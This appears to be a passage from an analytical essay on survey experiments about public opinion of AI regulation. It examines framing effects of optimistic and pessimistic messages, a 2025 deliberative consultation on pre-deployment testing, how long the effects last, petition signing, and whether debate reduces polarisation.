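In politics, people usually hear warnings and promises about AI from opposing sides. The balanced statement, which included both, increased demand for intervention by 4.0 points. If the two had cancelled out, the increase would have been about 2 points, halfway between −2.6 and +6.7, although chance could account for the difference. The balanced statement also increased support for tax credits, by about as much as the optimistic one did.

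This result fits the view that citizens want rules and promotion together. But the fictional politician had also promised to do both, so some readers may have agreed because the plan sounded reasonable. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show people both forecasts without any promise.

An older American experiment did test opposing forecasts about AI without attaching a policy promise. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 adults for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Randomly assigned groups read a message that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a message that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", both messages, or neither. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI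 altogether.

The researchers reversed the scores for the question on a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (least favourable to AI) to 4. People who read only the hopeful message averaged 2.59, and those who read only the alarming one averaged 2.41. The average was 2.55 for people who read both and 2.50 for people who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful-only and alarming-only groups was statistically significant. Neither message had a clear effect by itself, so any cancelling out among people who read both was probably small.

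Pictures made no difference by themselves, but they strengthened a matching message. Support varied by only about half a point, from a high of 2.70 among people who read the hopeful message beside pictures of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri to a low of 2.22 among those who read the alarming message beside pictures of film villains such as the Terminator.

The combined score would make a person who wanted both public funding and binding rules look simply pro-AI, because the only restriction in the survey was a total ban. The experiment shows that a sentence can slightly change people's general attitude to AI, but not whether they would accept subsidies in exchange for safety tests.

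The gap between the hopeful and alarming messages in 2020 was 0.17 standard deviations. Effects in the 2025 experiment on the environment were not much larger, except where the text closely matched the policy. Judging by the reported standard errors, the gap between people who read good news and those who read bad news was about 0.2 standard deviations for environmental rules and about 0.4 for heating and cooling subsidies. A paragraph of facts can therefore change opinions on a specific, unfamiliar policy more easily than opinions on whether to restrain AI companies.

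### A decision after ten arguments

The University of Maryland's public consultation survey gave people much more to consider. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, 1,202 US adults from volunteer online panels spent about 20 minutes on the questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They first read a briefing on the benefits and dangers of AI. The main proposal would require tests before companies or public bodies could use an AI program for decisions with a major impact on people, such as decisions about loans, jobs or medical cover. The government or an approved independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

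Respondents judged five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternating order. The table summarises each pair and gives the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument for tests | Convincing (%) | Argument against tests | Convincing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83 | Caution would raise costs and hurt innovation | 60 |
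| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their rivals | 84 | Industry can develop tests faster than government | 64 |
| Faulty programs have already done serious harm | 84 | Companies are already legally liable for harm | 62 |
| Companies use AI to exploit their customers | 82 | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59 |
| Many AI programs are biased | 77 | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69 |

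After considering these arguments, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. Since 69% found the opposing argument about biased officials convincing, at least 48% of all respondents (79 + 69 − 100) found it convincing and still favoured the tests. Strength of feeling differed more between the two sides than the table suggests. Between 33% and 47% found each argument for the tests very convincing, compared with 19% to 25% for the arguments against.

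Some of the 79% who favoured the tests were lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% of respondents rated the proposal above 5 and another 15% gave it exactly 5. So at least 9% of respondents favoured the tests but rated them no better than just tolerable.

Republicans (84%) were at least as supportive as Democrats (81%), although Democrats favor regulation more in most other American polls. Perhaps party mattered less because judging the proposal did not involve judging the president. Support was lowest among independents (63%), who had also read and heard the least about AI before the survey.

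The survey had no control group that skipped the briefing, so it does not show what the briefing changed. In other American polls, adding an argument against rules has usually changed the result by only a few points, so the briefing may not have changed much. But people in those polls read only two or three sentences, while this survey gave them a briefing and ten arguments.

Experts from both sides reviewed the material, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That makes deliberate bias unlikely, but the two sides had different kinds of evidence. One argument for the tests described a state computer system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and some of them lost their homes afterward. The arguments against mostly described future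 costs or general principles, which are harder to picture. Respondents also read a comparison with drug testing before the first argument.

How a briefing describes AI can affect what people worry about. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and is not conscious. In focus groups, people who heard this became less afraid that AI would take over. In survey experiments, explaining where the data come from made people more aware that AI can be biased. An accurate briefing of this kind could therefore lead people to support rules against discrimination, while an accurate briefing with more about AI escaping human control might lead them to support limits on the most powerful systems.

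Such briefings try to fill a large gap in knowledge. Battiston and colleagues found that only 24% of respondents could pick the correct description of how chatbots work from three options. The Americans who read news about AI and the environment then rated themselves less informed on the subject than those who read nothing, by 4 to 5 points out of 100. They may have realised how much they did not know. People this unsure of their knowledge may well change their minds again when they read more news.

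### How long the effects last

Only the three-country study surveyed its respondents again. In December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the first survey, 2,991 of them responded. The researchers found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any particular policy.

The follow-up could have missed a weaker effect because its sample was small. If the four groups were similar in size, each had about 750 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups was about 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected an original effect of 6.7 points if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed one that had shrunk to 3 points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won the US election and the German government had collapsed. The result is good evidence that a single statement does not have a large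 and lasting effect.

The other experiments measured opinions only once, within minutes of the message. Respondents may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who has just read that AI saves energy in buildings can easily work out the expected answer to a question about subsidising that use. The measured effects are therefore probably the largest that a single message would produce.

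Opinion can stay stable for a long time despite a steady flow of news. When the Program for Public Consultation ran a similar survey in March 2024, 81% favoured testing AI programs before use. By August 2025 the figure was 79%, and support for government audits had gone from 77% to 78%. Support changed most for an international treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control, falling from 81% to 74%.

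Larger changes have followed events that people could see for themselves. Support for regulation among American local officials rose sharply after ChatGPT was released, although the release may not explain the whole rise. The officials encountered ChatGPT repeatedly, in the news and at work, whereas people in the experiments read one paragraph. None of the experiments tested repeated messages, which parties and companies normally use to try to persuade people.

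### Saying yes and signing

Majority support for rules puts little pressure on politicians if few people will act on their opinion. The three-country experiment used petitions on Change.org, a public petition website, to test whether people would act. Respondents could choose to support an optimistic petition that asked politicians to promote AI, a pessimistic one that asked them to protect workers from it, or a balanced one that asked for both. At the end of the survey, a link took them to the petition they had chosen.

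About 43% said they would sign a petition, and about 3% did. Of the people who had said yes, only around one in fifteen followed through. The test was somewhat harsh, because the survey company did not allow the link next to the question, and people saw it only after finishing the survey. But signing a petition is one of the easiest political acts, much easier than changing one's vote or going to a protest.

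The researchers calculate that a 3% signing rate would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States. Reaching that number would require showing every adult the petition and persuading them to read about AI first, as the survey did. The more realistic conclusion is that support for government action on AI was broad but shallow in late 2024. The issue had low salience, meaning that people held an opinion on it but rarely acted on it.

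The people who signed were not representative of those who had said they would. Of the 320 signers, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Choices within the survey were much closer among respondents who had read no statement, of whom 16% chose the balanced petition, 17% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The balanced petition's lead among people willing to act modestly supports the view that citizens want promotion and protection together. It was also the safest petition to sign in public. In the follow-up survey, people associated it least with anger and fear and most with political correctness.

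The share of people who said they would sign fell by 3.0 points after they read the optimistic statement and by 3.5 points after they read the balanced one. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces engagement. They use this to explain why party leaders in all three countries seldom mentioned AI in their Facebook posts or election programmes, since politicians gain little from raising an issue that makes voters less active.

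That conclusion is too broad. Warnings, which a campaign for strict rules would use, did not discourage people from signing. The falls were also clear only in the US, at about 5 points each, and not in Germany or Italy. They may only reflect that someone who has just read a reassuring speech has less reason to sign anything. The falls also concern what people said they would do, because the researchers could not match the actual signatures to the statements people had read.

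The politics of AI have also changed since 2024, and about half of American voters now say they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted to slow AI development. But AI is still a low priority for most of them, so these answers may overstate how much the issue will affect their votes, just as the 43% figure overstated how many people would sign. For now, a government can probably ignore the majority who want AI rules without losing many votes. A serious accident or a wave of layoffs could change that quickly, because most voters already support rules and would only need to care more about them.

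### Whether debate brings people together

Battiston and colleagues also claim that political messages about AI reduce polarisation. Some of their evidence is persuasive. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. People moved towards the opposing view instead of defending their own more firmly.

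The claim itself rests on a formula:

polarisation = 4 × (share choosing the optimistic petition) × (share choosing the pessimistic petition)

The shares count only people who chose a petition. The index has a maximum of 1, when half choose each extreme, and is 0 when one or both extremes have no supporters. For the people who actually signed, it is 4 × 0.12 × 0.36, or about 0.17. The researchers compare this with 0.33 for the opinions about AI and jobs that respondents wrote at the start, and report that polarisation almost halved.

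But the first figure describes what people wanted politicians to do, and the second describes what they expected to happen to jobs. Someone who expects heavy job losses can sign the balanced petition without becoming less pessimistic. The index can also fall when people on one side do not sign any petition. After the balanced statement, the share choosing the optimistic petition fell by 3.4 points, and the share willing to sign any petition fell by about as much. Some of the apparent moderation may therefore come from optimists who chose not to sign but had not changed their minds. The index did not fall after the pessimistic statement.

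The statements increased polarisation in some groups, including people over 65, those who disliked technology, and workers whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. A campaign against AI would probably target these groups.

A larger problem is that the politician in the experiment had no party. On most divisive issues, voters learn their side's position and then adopt it, which respondents could not do here. Low polarisation in 2024 may only show that the parties had not yet chosen sides. A US study from June 2025, described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found opinions on AI less polarised than opinions on climate science, and its lead author, Dror Walter, said AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". To test how a real debate would affect opinions, researchers could attribute the optimistic statement to one party's leader and the pessimistic statement to the other's, then swap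 them for half the respondents. If supporters followed their own leader in both versions, party loyalty would be shaping their views on AI more than the arguments were.
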